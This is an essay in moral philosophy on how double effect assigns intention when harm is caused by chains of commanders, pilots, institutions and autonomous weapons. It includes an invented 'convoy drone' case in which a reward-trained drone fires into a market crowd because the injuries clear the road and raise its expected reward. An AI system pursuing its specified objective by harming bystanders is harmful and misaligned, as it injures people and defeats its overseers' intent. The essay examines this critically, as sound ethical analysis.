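# Whose intention counts under double effect when an autonomous system causes harm

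## What does double effect ask about intention, and why does delegation to a machine strain it?

Double effect is the doctrine in moral philosophy that a person may sometimes cause harm as a foreseen side effect of pursuing a good end, even where it would be wrong to cause the same harm as an end or as a means. Catholic moral theologians developed it, and secular philosophers now discuss it too, mostly in connection with war, medicine and self-defence. Its verdicts depend on what the agent intends, so applying it requires an agent whose intentions can be examined. In the usual examples, one person makes the plan, knows its effects and carries it out. A delegated system is a machine that selects some of its own actions in carrying out a task people have given it. When people use one, these roles are divided among several people and the machine.

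### Aquinas and the four conditions

The usual source for the doctrine is *Whether it is lawful to kill a man in self-defense*, an article in the *Summa Theologica* by the thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas (quoted here from the English text in CCEL, an online library of Christian writings). Aquinas writes that "nothing hinders one act from having two effects", and that a person may intend only one of them. A man who fights off an attacker may save his own life and also kill the attacker. The moral character of his act comes from what he intends, so the act is lawful if he intends to save his life.

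Aquinas sets two limits on self-defence. The force must be proportionate to the end, so a man who uses more violence than his defence needs acts unlawfully even if his intention is good. A private person also may not intend to kill, even in self-defence. Aquinas makes an exception for those with public authority, such as a soldier fighting the enemy or an officer struggling with robbers, because they direct the killing to the public good, but even they sin if they act from private hatred. He does not extend the exception to killing bystanders.

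Scholars disagree about whether this passage states the modern doctrine. Mangan, in *An Historical Analysis of the Principle of Double Effect*, traces the dispute to the word "intend". If Aquinas used it only for a person's ultimate end, he forbade the defender to kill for the sake of killing but allowed him to choose the attacker's death as a means. Vicente Alonso defended that reading in a 1937 dissertation. Mangan replies that Aquinas elsewhere speaks of people intending intermediate ends. He adds that the remark about soldiers supports this, because Aquinas describes the soldier as intending a death that is a means to the common good. Mangan's reply is good, but it settles only what Aquinas meant. Under the modern doctrine, anyone who chooses a harm as a means clearly intends it.

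Mangan's own formulation, published in 1949, has become a standard one. A person may perform an action that he foresees will have a good effect and a bad effect if four conditions hold at the same time:

1. The action, taken by itself, is good or at least morally neutral.
2. The person intends the good effect and does not intend the bad one.
3. The bad effect is not the means that produces the good effect.
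4. There is a reason for allowing the bad effect that is serious enough in proportion to it.

The second and third conditions together form the intention condition, which requires that the agent intend the good effect and not intend the bad one, either as an end or as a means.

Meeting the intention condition is never enough to make an act permissible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* gives the example of a doctor who treats the pain of kidney stones with a lethal dose of morphine. The doctor may aim only to relieve pain, but the relief is far too small a good to justify the death. Michael Walzer, a theorist of just war, would also require people who cause foreseen harm to accept some risk or sacrifice of their own to reduce it. The doctrine does not condemn every intended harm, and it allows surgeons to amputate limbs to save their patients' lives. Its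 traditional Catholic form absolutely forbids killing an innocent person as a means. Secular versions often require only a stronger justification for harm as a means than for the same harm as a side effect.

### The terror bomber and the tactical bomber

Philosophers usually explain the intention condition by comparing two pilots who want to weaken the same enemy. The best-known version comes from Michael Bratman, a philosopher of action, and Information Philosopher's *Double Effect* quotes it. The terror bomber plans to bomb a school, killing the children inside and so terrifying the population. The tactical bomber, whom Bratman calls Strategic Bomber, plans to bomb a munitions plant. He knows this will kill the children in the school next door, and after much worry he has concluded that destroying the plant is worth their deaths. Philosophers normally stipulate that the two raids kill the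 same number of children with equal certainty, so neither the death toll nor the pilots' foresight can explain a difference between them.

Both pilots aim at victory, but the deaths are a means to it for the terror bomber and a side effect for the tactical bomber. Delaney (2006), in *Two Cheers for "Closeness"*, describes a common test under which part of a plan is a means if it helps bring about the end or some earlier stage of the plan. The terror bomber's plan needs the deaths to frighten the enemy, whereas the tactical bomber's plan would still destroy the munitions plant without them.

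The causal test needs care because a harm can contribute to a good end by accident. Suppose news of the deaths beside the munitions plant hastens the enemy's surrender. The tactical bomber was not relying on those deaths, so it would be odd to say that he used them. The *New Catholic Encyclopedia*, whose version of the conditions the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reprints, explains that an agent who failed the third condition would be using a bad means to a good end. To use something as a means is to give it a place in a plan. The third condition therefore concerns somebody's plan as much as the second does, and applying it requires knowing whose plan that is.

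A pilot might describe his intentions in whatever way suited him, so we need another way to tell what his plan includes. Bratman's account offers three marks of an intention, and Di Nucci explains in *Double Effect and Terror Bombing* how they apply to the two pilots.

Someone who intends a result must work out how to bring it about. The terror bomber has decided to kill the children, so he must choose the time of day and the bombs for that purpose. The tactical bomber must work out how to destroy the plant, but he doesn't have to work out how to make sure that the children die.

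An intention also rules out conflicting plans. Suppose a troop movement would be useful but would lead the enemy to evacuate the children. The terror bomber's intention rules out ordering it, because an empty school would defeat his plan. The tactical bomber has no such reason to hold back and might be glad to see the children go.

Finally, an intention guides effort. If the terror bomber learns in mid-flight that the children have moved to a different school, he will try to find them and bomb them there, while the tactical bomber will carry on to the plant.

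These marks concern what a pilot would do if circumstances changed, so an observer can look for them without first deciding whether the raid was wrong. This is an advantage because, according to research by Joshua Knobe described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people are more inclined to say that someone brought about a result intentionally when they disapprove of the result. Delaney warns philosophers against a similar habit, "backsolving", in which they first decide that an act is wrong and then classify its harms as intended so that double effect rules it out. The marks have also been useful outside ethics. Cohen and Levesque's *Intention is choice with commitment* analyses Bratman's three roles in a formal theory whose principles provide specifications for artificial agents.

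Bratman denies only that the tactical bomber intends to kill the children. He does not deny that the bomber kills them intentionally, in the everyday sense in which people do intentionally what they do knowingly. He also allows that the bomber might have been willing to bomb a school if that had been his only option.

Di Nucci takes that concession as a reason to doubt that the difference between the pilots matters morally as much as double effect claims. Suppose both pilots believe that either killing the children or destroying the munitions would weaken the enemy. Then the terror bomber chose the worse of two means to the same goal, and a simple duty against such choices explains what he did wrong without double effect. Suppose instead that the terror bomber believes only killing the children will work, while the tactical bomber believes only destroying the munitions will. Then each pilot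 might have acted as the other did if he had held the other's beliefs, and it is hard to see why one should be morally better.

A defender can answer that the doctrine assesses the plan an agent adopts, and that what the agent would have done with other beliefs is a question about his character. Di Nucci considers a similar reply and asks what could make the two actions morally different, since the same things happen in both. To answer this fair question, the defender has to explain why it is worse to harm people by using them in a plan than to harm them as a side effect of carrying one out.

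### Closeness, and direct and indirect agency

It is also hard to say how much an intended means includes, a difficulty philosophers call the problem of closeness. Jonathan Bennett pointed out that the terror bomber needs the civilians only to look dead until the enemy surrenders, so perhaps he intends only that. Delaney answers that something has to make them look dead, and the terror bomber chooses killing as the means. This answer does not cover a case that Delaney takes from Mark Johnston, in which an enemy in an impregnable fortress watches screens that show only whether nuclear weapons have gone off over civilian targets. The attackers set off the weapons and the enemy surrenders on seeing this, so the deaths play no causal part. Philippa Foot suggested that some harms are so close to what an agent intends that they must count as intended too, but nobody has found a precise measure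 of closeness. McMahan's *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect* (1994) shows why a loose measure is risky. Someone whose only defence against a murderous attacker is a flame-thrower may, on Aquinas's view, intend to stop the attacker without intending to kill him. But if killing is so close to making people look dead that the terror bomber must intend it, it may also be so close to stopping an attacker with fire that the defender must intend it. A very strict reading of "means" has the opposite fault. An agent's purposes rarely require that anyone actually be harmed, so double effect would forbid almost nothing.

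In *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, Warren Quinn (1989) tried to avoid the problem by changing the doctrine's test to one that distinguishes direct from indirect agency. In harmful direct agency, the agent deliberately involves the victims in something because their involvement serves his purpose, and they are harmed at least partly as a result. In harmful indirect agency, either the agent intends no such involvement or the involvement he intends does not contribute to the harm. Direct agency needs the stronger justification. The terror bomber plainly intends his bombs to strike the civilians, which is enough for direct agency whether or not he intends their deaths. Quinn argues that using people is worse because the agent offensively presumes that the victim is available for his purposes. McMahan finds the proposal promising but too broad. If a man asks his rich uncle to go out in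 the rain and close the car windows, and lightning kills the uncle, the errand seems to count as harmful direct agency. Quinn restricts his principle to acts that would violate a right even without the intention, which clears the innocent nephew. But it also clears a nephew who sends his uncle out hoping for the one-in-a-million strike that will bring him the inheritance. The two errands have the same causal structure but differ in what the nephew intends.

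### Permissibility and blame

Double effect is normally a doctrine about permissibility, or whether an agent may perform an act. Di Nucci calls this the strongest and most common interpretation. Blame is a separate judgement about the person who performed the act. For example, a nurse who injects poison from a bottle that someone else has labelled as medicine acts impermissibly but may deserve no blame.

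People can also be to blame for harms they never intended. Aquinas considers killing by chance in the article after the one on self-defence in CCEL's text. He holds that a man who accidentally kills someone while doing something lawful is guilty if he took too little care, but not if he took due care. By that standard, an engineer who neglected to test a weapon could be guilty of a death without having failed the intention condition. Writers on autonomous weapons also describe a responsibility gap, in which no one seems fairly answerable for a harm because a machine chose the harmful act. But the fact that no one intended a harm does not show that everyone is innocent, since someone may have been careless.

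Some philosophers, including T. M. Scanlon, deny that an agent's intentions bear on permissibility in the way that double effect requires. The question of whose intention counts presupposes that intentions do matter in this way.

### The convoy drone

An invented case, the convoy drone, illustrates the difficulty. Engineers train an armed drone to protect convoys. The drone tries many courses of action, and the training process adjusts it towards those that earn more of a numerical reward, which the engineers give when a convoy arrives. Later a commander orders the drone to protect a convoy, and an operator launches it. The convoy's road runs past a crowded market. The drone has learned that when a few people at a roadside market are hurt, the rest flee and the road clears. It fires into the crowd. None of the engineers planned this, nor did the commander or the operator.

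The drone fires because firing has the higher expected reward under the measure that shaped it. Suppose a convoy's arrival is worth a reward of 1. If the drone holds its fire, the convoy has a 0.6 chance of arriving, so the expected reward is 0.6. Firing raises that chance to 0.9 but subtracts 0.1 from the reward, so the expected reward is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. Now suppose that people did not run away when others were hurt, so that firing did nothing to clear the road. The chance of arrival would stay at 0.6, and firing would lower the expected reward to 0.5. Firing therefore increases the expected reward only because hurting people clears the road.

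The injuries are a means by Delaney's causal test, because they make the crowd run, which clears the road and helps the convoy arrive. If the drone had instead fired at gunmen attacking the trucks on the same road, and fragments had struck the same people at the market, the injuries would have done nothing for the convoy. They would have been a side effect, and the next question under the doctrine would be whether they were proportionate to the good of stopping the attack. This contrast looks much like the one between the terror bomber and the tactical bomber, but no one in the market incident is in the terror bomber's position. The commander wanted the convoy to arrive and had no plan that involved hurting anyone at the market. If the crowd had gone home early, the commander would have had no reason to look for another crowd.

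Mangan's conditions do not settle such a case. They concern "a person" who performs an action, foresees its effects and intends some of them, and they assume that the same person does all three. Under that assumption, the two parts of the intention condition usually give the same result, because someone who knowingly relies on a harm to produce a good thereby intends the harm. They give different results in the market incident, where the injuries were a means to the convoy's arrival but none of the people involved had made them part of a plan.

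The example of the bombers was already somewhat simplified in having a single agent. In one version, as Di Nucci tells it, the pilot is ordered to bomb a munitions factory one day and civilians the next. Somebody else made both plans, but the pilot still knows what each raid is for, and she can adopt that purpose as her own or refuse to fly.

In *Whether one and the same external action can be both good and evil*, again in CCEL's text, Aquinas considers the objection that a servant is like a tool, so whatever the servant does is the master's action. He replies that the action is the master's only in so far as it comes from the master's command, and the servant's in so far as it comes from the servant's own will. A single outward act can therefore be good in respect of one person's will and bad in respect of another's. This reply works because master and servant both have wills to assess.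 A hammer has no will, so what it does belongs to the carpenter. Like a servant, the convoy drone selected a way of carrying out its task that nobody had commanded, but it is a manufactured thing like the hammer, and it is far from obvious that it has a will that could be good or bad.

There are several candidates for the agent whose intention the doctrine should assess. One is the designer, a person who specifies, programs or trains the system. The designers chose the specified objective, which is the goal, rule or reward written down for the machine. In this case they rewarded arrival and penalised firing, but they finished their work before anyone had chosen this road or this convoy. Another candidate is the deployer, the person or body that decides to use the system for a purpose. Here the deployer is the commander, who supplied the end that made the mission worth undertaking and left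 the method to the drone. The operator, who launches or supervises the system in a particular use, performed the last human act before the shooting. The company that built the drone or the army that sent it might also have intentions as an organisation, which need not match those of any member. The drone is the only candidate that selected the injuries because they would help the convoy arrive, but philosophers disagree about whether a machine can intend anything. If it cannot, the people at the market were hurt as a means to the convoy's arrival although nobody intended to hurt them.

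## When one person orders and another acts, whose intention counts?

Armies separated planning from action long before anyone built an autonomous weapon. An officer picks a target and a pilot bombs it. The officer may know things the pilot doesn't, and the two may want different things from the same raid. Philosophers, theologians and lawyers have worked out ways to judge such cases, and their answers don't always agree.

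### The commander's two pilots

McMahan (2009), in *Intention, Permissibility, Terrorism, and War*, imagines a commander in a just war who wants to destroy a military facility next to a children's hospital. The commander has correctly judged that the facility matters enough to justify destroying the hospital as a side effect. He has two pilots to choose from, and he knows their abilities and motives. One would fly the mission for the right reason but is incompetent. Enemy defences would probably shoot him down, and if they didn't, he would probably miss. The other is almost certain to hit the target, but he would drop the bomb only to destroy the hospital, because he hopes to win the war by terror.

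McMahan thinks the competent pilot would act impermissibly but the commander may still send him. His reason is that people are primarily responsible for their own actions and intentions. A commander is also responsible for what his subordinates do, but their intentions remain their own responsibility. No one may act on a wrongful intention, but we have much less reason to stop others from doing so, especially when the intention is the only thing wrong with the act.

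McMahan admits that the commander has some reason to prefer the other pilot. The terror bomber will stain his own moral record, and he may wrong the children more by killing them as a means than a tactical bomber would by killing them as a side effect. But the importance of the mission outweighs this. To show how little these reasons matter, McMahan compares two rescues. Someone can either stop a murderer from pushing 100 people over a cliff or stop 101 other people from stumbling off one. If the murderer could do no further harm, McMahan would save the 101. With 100 lives at stake on each side, he would still prevent the accidents if doing so also spared one more person a broken leg.

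The verdict on the two pilots depends on the commander's confidence that the competent one will bomb only the facility. But Bratman's account implies that a terror bomber would go after the children if they moved. A commander who is responsible for his subordinates' behaviour must therefore care about their intentions, at least as evidence of what they will do. McMahan can accept this, but it makes the competent pilot a riskier choice than he first appears.

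### A commander who wants terror

Now suppose the commander wants to kill the children to frighten the enemy, while the pilot believes the raid is tactical. The commander need not lie about the target. Kamm (2004), in *Failures of Just War Theory*, points out that a terror bomber does not have to hit civilians directly. If he lacks the fuel to reach the children, he can bomb a munitions building because he knows the explosion will kill them. A commander can order the bombing for the same reason and mention only the building. The pilot, who knows about the children, accepts their deaths as a proportionate side effect of destroying it.

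If each person answers for his own intentions, the commander acts wrongly in giving this order and the pilot may do nothing wrong in obeying it. Kamm describes a common way of telling their intentions apart, the Counterfactual Test. The test is whether a rational agent would have a reason not to act if the harm were not going to happen and everything else stayed the same. If the explosion would somehow leave the children unhurt, the commander would have a reason to call off the raid, but the pilot would not.

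How we judge the pilot also depends on whether the building was worth bombing. If it was, he did what a fully informed tactical bomber could permissibly have done. But if the commander invented its importance, the pilot killed the children for no military gain. McMahan distinguishes between what is permissible given the agent's beliefs, given his evidence and given the facts, and he thinks each has a legitimate role in moral thought. If the pilot was deceived about the building's importance, his raid was permissible given his beliefs, and perhaps given his evidence, but not given the facts.

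One version of double effect would also clear the commander if the building was worth bombing. The law professor Sherry Colb proposed that the doctrine should allow a proportionate harm whenever one can plausibly identify a permissible intention that could explain the act (Dorf on Law, *Intentionally targeting civilians and proportionality (in general and in Israel and Gaza)*, 2023). A commander with a tactical aim could have given the same order, so the order passes Colb's test. Anyone who still thinks this commander was wrong to give it must appeal to his actual intention.

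When Oxford University proposed an honorary degree for Harry Truman, Elizabeth Anscombe, a philosopher there, accused him of murder for ordering the atomic bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki as president of the United States. In *Mr. Truman's Degree*, Anscombe (1956) argues that choosing to kill the innocent as a means to one's ends is always murder, that the bombings were plainly a case of this, and that the decision was Truman's. She grants that the bombs probably saved a huge number of lives, given the conditions at the time, but holds that the Allies had helped create those conditions by insisting on unconditional surrender and disregarding Japan's wish to negotiate.

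Anscombe reports that the speaker who defended the degree argued that Truman had not made the bombs by himself or decided to drop them without consulting anybody. She ridicules this as the claim that nobody can hold a man responsible just because "his is the signature at the foot of the order". The bomber crews, unlike the deceived pilot, knew that they were attacking cities. But her charge against Truman does not depend on whether the crews shared his purpose, because he chose the deaths as a means.

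Anscombe thinks a commander who attacks munitions factories as carefully as he can does not commit murder, even if he knows as a matter of statistical certainty that innocent people will die. But she adds that unscrupulousness in considering the possibilities can turn such an attack into murder. This matters for people who give orders from a distance, because they can avoid intending a harm by not looking into it. Wiseman argues that Anscombe's book *Intention*, one of the founding works of modern philosophy of action, grew out of the same ethical and political disputes as the pamphlet.

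### Formal and material cooperation

Catholic theologians have long discussed people who help others do wrong. In 1679 Pope Innocent XI condemned the claim that a servant commits no mortal sin if, for fear of his master's displeasure, he knowingly helps the master climb through a window to violate a young woman. The servant does not seek to violate the woman himself and only holds the ladder. According to *Avoiding illicit connection with evil* (Flannery, 2021), the theologian Alphonsus Liguori later took a distinction between formal and material cooperation from a tradition that developed in the century before this condemnation.

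Germain Grisez's manual of moral theology, available on Catholic Bridge, quotes Alphonsus's definition of formal and material cooperation. A person cooperates formally when he shares in the other person's bad will, which is always sinful. He cooperates materially when he contributes only to the bad action, without intending the wrong. Grisez's *Living a Christian Life*, also on that site, says material cooperation is sometimes justifiable, depending on whether its side effects are acceptable. The conditions on the cooperator's help are therefore much like those double effect places on an act. He must not aim at the wrong, and he must have a good enough reason for contributing to it.

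For example, an employer who pays a worker without intending the evil the worker will do with the money cooperates materially at most, as Church Life Journal's *How to Vaccinate Like a Catholic* explains. Someone who gives a man money so that he will spend it on evil cooperates formally.

Many writers summarise the distinction by saying that a formal cooperator shares the wrongdoer's intention. Flannery denies that this was Alphonsus's own position, but the summary is still useful if we do not confuse intending with wanting. Thomistica's *Some Simple Mistakes about Formal Cooperation* (2012) argues that if they were the same, nobody could coerce another person into formal cooperation. A pilot who hates his orders but sets out to kill civilians because his commander needs them dead has still adopted the commander's plan. A good motive does not prevent cooperation from being formal either.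 *Living a Christian Life* and other Catholic texts treat formal cooperation as always wrong, and *Cooperation in evil or complicity in evil?* applies the rule to a person who advises a criminal to shoot only at his victim's legs. The adviser wants to reduce the harm, but he tells the criminal to do something wrong and intends him to do it.

McMahan's commander gives an aircraft and an order to a pilot who will use them to commit an act of terror. The commander does not share the pilot's plan, since he would be glad to find the hospital empty. His cooperation is therefore material, and the importance of the target may justify it. So far the Catholic distinction supports McMahan's verdict.

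The theologians' view would not support the commander if he had persuaded the pilot to fly by telling him how many children were in the hospital. Grisez counts it as formal cooperation when a person's purpose includes that someone else commit a sin, and this commander would be using the pilot's murderous purpose to get the mission flown. McMahan seems willing to allow even that. He discusses an example from the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson in which Alfred wants to hasten his dying wife's death. He has bought what he thinks is poison, but it is really the only cure for her illness. McMahan says that if the cure is so rare and expensive that nobody can demand that Alfred give it up, we ought to encourage him to give it to her in the belief that he is murdering her. So the theologians and McMahan can agree that a commander may sometimes tolerate a subordinate's bad intention, but they disagree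 about whether he may use it.

### The innocent agent

The pilot whose commander secretly wants terror does not cooperate in the terror, even materially. According to *Principle of Cooperation in Evil*, from the NCBC, a Catholic bioethics centre in the United States, a person cooperates only if he knows his action will contribute to the principal agent's act. This pilot knows he is following an order, but he does not know that the order is part of a plan to terrorise people by killing children.

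Criminal lawyers call such a person an innocent agent. He carries out the physical part of a crime but lacks the knowledge, intention or maturity that would make him guilty. The law treats the person who used him as having committed the crime himself. In *R v Michael*, an English case of 1840, a mother who wanted her baby dead gave the baby's nurse a bottle of laudanum, a preparation of opium, and told her it was medicine. The nurse saw no need for medicine and left the bottle on the mantelpiece. Some days later, the nurse's five-year-old son gave the baby a large dose, and the baby died. The court convicted the mother of murder.

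The mother intended to kill the baby, but the boy gave the poison, though she had expected the nurse to do it. The law could still connect her intention to the death because she had supplied the poison in order to kill the baby. By the same reasoning, the commander who wants terror kills the children by means of the pilot. If we apply double effect only to the pilot's flight, we classify the pilot as a tactical bomber and miss the commander's intentional killing.

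The pilot is an innocent agent only while he is ignorant of the raid's real purpose. If he discovers it and decides to help achieve it, both men are guilty. English and American lawyers would then traditionally describe the commander as someone who procured a crime that the pilot committed, though what the commander intended would be the same.

Criminal courts decide whom to punish, while double effect concerns which acts are permissible. The innocent agent is still useful to philosophers as a model of how one person's intention can govern another person's act.

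### War as the act of a collective

The Israeli philosopher Noam Zohar thinks that an account of individuals' intentions is incomplete. In *Double Effect and Double Intention*, Zohar (2007) agrees with much of McMahan's analysis but argues that describing a war only as a set of individual acts is misleading, because war is also a conflict between nations that act through their armies. Even the concepts of an air force and of tactical bombing presuppose a collective. McMahan contrasts his individualism with a collectivism that leaves no room for individual responsibility. Zohar rejects this choice and proposes a dual perspective that judges both the individuals and the collective.

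His example is the Israeli military's report on its bombing of a building in Qana, in southern Lebanon, on 30 July 2006, which killed civilians, including children. According to the IDF's *Completion of inquiry into July 30th incident in Qana* (2006), its aircraft fired two missiles, one of which apparently failed to explode. The attack followed guidelines for firing on suspicious structures near rocket-launching sites, in villages whose residents the military had warned to leave. The military said it had information that there were no civilians in the building and that "terrorists" were using it to hide. It said it would not have attacked if its information had shown that civilians were there. The chief of staff ordered a review of the guidelines.

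This explanation concerns the military as a whole. Pilots do not normally write such guidelines, and the people who wrote these had presumably never considered this building. Philosophers ask what a pilot would have done with different information to find out what he intended, and the military made a similar claim about what it would have done itself.

Critics also directed their questions at the military as an organisation. Human Rights Watch (2006) complained that the military had not said whether it believed fighters were in or around the building during or just before the attack. Two witnesses told Human Rights Watch that no fighters were in the area. Survivors told Amnesty International that they had been in the building for about two weeks and that Israeli forces must have known they were there. If the survivors were right, the military may have known things the pilots did not, and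 asking the pilots what they foresaw would not settle what the military foresaw.

An opinion article on Ynetnews, an Israeli news site, went further and argued that a state cannot have a policy of bombing fighters wherever they go, including crowded residential areas, without having a policy of killing civilians. A defender of double effect should reject this inference, because a policy can make deaths certain without being intended to cause them. But considering the policy as a whole, as the article does, matters for proportionality. Each pilot in a long campaign may reasonably expect to kill no civilians on his own mission, while the planners can be almost sure that a hundred missions will kill some. No single pilot is in a position to decide whether the whole campaign is worth those deaths.

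Zohar does not want the collective perspective to replace judgements about pilots. He mentions repeated anecdotes of Israeli pilots who decided at the last moment not to release their bombs, because they realised they would harm far more civilians than their briefing had suggested. He credits them with moral courage, which would make no sense if only the air force's decisions could be judged.

### Three ways to assign the intention

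These arguments suggest three ways to apply the intention condition when several people bring about a harm. We might judge each person separately by his own plan, as McMahan does. We might judge the group whose act it was. Or we might find the person who decided to use the harm as a means, and attribute to him whatever others unwittingly do to carry out his plan.

Judging each person separately works well when somebody has made the harm part of his plan, but sometimes knowledge is so scattered that nobody has. Suppose an analyst ranks past raids on munitions plants by how quickly the nearby town surrendered, and a planning office then orders raids on plants like those hit in the top-ranked raids. Those earlier plants all stood beside schools, and the towns surrendered because the raids killed children, but nobody in the office has noticed this. The pilots foresee some deaths and believe them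 to be proportionate. The office is choosing its targets as a terror bomber would, yet everyone in it passes the intention condition.

McMahan can reply that the deaths cause the surrender but are not anyone's means to it, because a means has to be used by an agent with a purpose. On this view, the analyst and the planners may still be seriously at fault, but only for carelessness, since they should have asked why some raids worked so much better than others. This reply does not account for the fact that the office's procedure picked these schools because earlier deaths at such schools had been useful.

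A collective model might capture this by treating the selection as the office's act. The danger is that the group's purpose will then excuse its members. The competent pilot in McMahan's case could say that the air force was bombing a military facility and that he was merely its agent. In *Collectivist Defenses of the Moral Equality of Combatants*, McMahan attacks the idea that soldiers act as agents of their collective and not as individuals. He argues that soldiers' limited knowledge does not rescue this idea, because the risk of doing wrong is a reason to refuse to fight. Zohar's dual perspective avoids the danger because it adds a judgement about the group without replacing the one about the pilot. It is less clear what a pilot should do when the two judgements conflict, and the model requires groups to have intentions, which many philosophers doubt.

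Counting the intention of whoever devised the plan fits Anscombe's view of Truman and the law's view of the mother with the laudanum, but it seems to go wrong with McMahan's competent pilot. The commander devised the raid for an acceptable purpose, so the pilot would benefit from a good intention he does not share. A defender of this approach can answer that the pilot has his own plan, in which the same explosion is a way of killing children. One raid can belong to two plans, much as one outward act can belong to both Aquinas's master and his servant.

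With this amendment, the model comes close to judging each person separately, except that people also answer for the acts of those they use. It gives plausible verdicts on both commanders and on Truman, and it seems the best account of divided action among human beings. It still cannot explain what is distinctively wrong in the planning office, where the harm serves as a means but no one devised the plan that relies on it.

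### When the subordinate is a machine

McMahan's commander can leave the pilot's intentions to the pilot because the pilot is a person and can answer for them. If a drone cannot answer for anything, the commander still answers for its behaviour, but nobody takes the share of responsibility that a pilot would have had. There may be nothing further to answer for if the drone has no intentions, but the way the convoy drone chooses its actions still affects whom it harms. A drone that selected only armed attackers would not have fired into the market crowd.

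The innocent agent is an obvious model for a machine, and it works when somebody has a guilty plan. If the commander had set the drone to fire at the market so that the crowd would run, he would be in the same position as the mother who supplied the laudanum, or a man who fires a gun. In the actual incident, nobody behind the drone had such a plan. The legal rule connects one person's existing intention to another's act, so it cannot supply an intention that nobody had. The mother planned the death, though not how the baby would get the dose, whereas the commander planned neither the shooting nor the injuries.

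A machine also differs from a deceived person in how it would respond to the truth. The pilot whose commander wants terror might discover the plan and refuse to fly, and the pilots Zohar mentions held back because of what they saw from the air. Their judgement protected the civilians regardless of what the mission's planners intended. The convoy drone's choice already depended on the fact that hurting people would make the crowd run, so more accurate information about this would not have stopped it unless the engineers had designed it to stop.

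The commander's position changes once he knows how the drone works. Suppose he reads a report on the market incident, learns that convoys arrive more often when the drone fires into crowds than when it does not, and sends the same drone out again because of its better record. He is now relying on the injuries as a means, even if he regrets them, because the drone owes its greater success to them. If its shots hurt nobody, the crowd would stay and he would have no reason to prefer this drone to one that holds its fire. His case differs from that of McMahan's commander, who knowingly sent a terror bomber for the sake of a military target, because that bomber's skill would have destroyed the facility whatever the bomber thought about the hospital.

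Before anyone wrote such a report, nobody was relying on the injuries in that way, so the market incident resembles the planning office case, with the drone's training in place of the analyst's list. But the list only influenced which orders people gave, and a person still carried out each raid for his own purpose. At the market, the drone itself chose to fire because of what the injuries would achieve. Whether the plan belonged to anyone therefore depends on whether a machine can have a plan in the sense that matters for double effect.

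## Can a machine have an intention of the kind double effect assesses?

A being can have intentions without having duties. A cat stalking a bird seems to intend to catch it, and will try another way round if its owner shuts a door, but nobody thinks the cat is acting impermissibly. The convoy drone might likewise have intentions but no duties. Whether it failed the intention condition depends on whether it intended to hurt the people at the market and whether it has any duty not to intend harm.

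### Doubts about whether machines intend anything

Johnson (2006), in *Computer systems*, argues that no computer can be a moral agent. She takes five conditions from standard accounts of human action: the agent has internal mental states, including beliefs, desires and an "intending to act"; the agent does something outwardly; the internal states cause that behaviour; the behaviour has an effect; and the effect falls on someone whom it can help or harm. Johnson thinks computers meet all of these conditions except the one about mental states. The convoy drone has internal states that make it fire, and firing hurts people, but on her view none of those states is an intending to act.

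To show what an intention adds to beliefs and desires, Johnson describes two men who have the same beliefs and desires about a woman called Mary. John picks up a gun and shoots her. Jack also has a gun within reach but does nothing. Johnson attributes the difference to John's freedom, since he chose to act and Jack did not. She considers the reply that some learning machines are also free in a way, because their programming does not fully determine what they do. She answers that we cannot know whether this resembles human freedom in the way that matters morally.

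That answer does not justify her conclusion that machines will never form intentions. If nobody can know whether the resemblance holds, we should be unsure whether they can. Many philosophers also deny that free choice requires indeterminism, and Bratman's three marks of an intention do not include it.

Johnson denies that machines are morally neutral. She says they have "intentionality", a philosophical term for being directed at something, which is broader than having an intention. A computer system has it because its designer made it ready to turn certain inputs into certain outputs. The user's intentionality then sets the system going. When a child steps on a landmine years after a war, neither the designers nor the soldiers intended to kill that child, but what they did intend explains why the mine was there and why it exploded. Johnson applies the same analysis to a program that learns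 better ways of planting worms in other people's computers. The designer and the user may not know exactly what it does, but she holds that designer, program and user "acted as one".

Johnson's account explains the market shooting as the combined result of the engineers', commander's and operator's aims and the drone's tendency to fire into crowds. But this doesn't mean that anyone intended to hurt people there. She accuses those who make and use the learning program of carelessness, because they engage in risky behaviour they may not fully understand.

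In *Can AI Weapons Make Ethical Decisions?*, Bellaby (2021) distinguishes between a weapon that operates autonomously and one that has autonomy. The first may select targets without human help, but it remains "an object of its operator's will" because it can act only within the framework people gave it. The second could reflect on its instructions and disagree with them, which would make it too unpredictable for an army to use. This distinction seems more relevant to duties than to intentions. A pilot too obedient ever to question an order to bomb a school would still have to work out how to kill the children and would intend to kill them.

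In *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015) argue that even an autonomous weapon that never chose a wrong target could not act for the right reasons, because it could not act for reasons at all. They consider Scanlon's account, on which treating something as a reason involves an attitude much like a belief, and Mark Schroeder's, on which it involves finding a consideration salient when thinking about what to do. They hold that artificial intelligence can do neither. They liken autonomous weapons to a sociopathic soldier, whom we would be uneasy about sending to war even if he killed only legitimate targets. They do not think this objection rules the weapons out, since it might be outweighed if the weapons made far fewer mistakes than soldiers do.

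If they are right, a machine can neither satisfy nor violate double effect. A drone that shot only at gunmen attacking the convoy would not intend to protect it, so the drone would fail the requirement to intend the good effect even though it behaved faultlessly.

*Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* (2022) replies that real soldiers do not always act for the right reasons either. It argues that a weapon incapable of acting for the wrong reason is preferable to a soldier who will probably, but not certainly, act for the right one. This is a good reply to worries about hatred or cruelty. It is less reassuring about the market case, where the drone shot people because their injuries were useful, not out of hatred.

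### Intention as what would change the choice

The phrase "because their injuries were useful" describes something real about the drone, whether or not the drone has a mind. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) define intention in a way that captures this in *The Reasons that Agents Act*. Under their definition, an agent intended an outcome that its action caused if doing something else would have been at least as good for the agent, had the same outcome still come about.

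In one of their examples, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. If the money were coming to him anyway, Bob would have no reason to light the fire, so he intended to get the money. If something else were going to destroy the car anyway, he would still want to light the fire, so he did not intend to destroy the car.

Ward and colleagues write the definition in terms of policies, which are rules for choosing actions. Let π be the policy the agent follows and π′ an alternative it could have followed. Let EU be expected utility, which for the drone is its expected reward, and let Y be an outcome or a set of outcomes. Leaving out a refinement about luck, the agent intends Y if

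EU(π) ≤ EU(π′, with Y fixed as it would be under π)

and if the inequality fails once we remove anything from Y. This second requirement keeps side effects out. Without it, we could add the loss of Alice's car to the insurance money and count both as intended. Y can contain several outcomes because people often act for several reasons, none of which would be enough alone. Someone might give to charity to help people, to impress her friends and to get a tax deduction, and keep her money if she could have only one of these.

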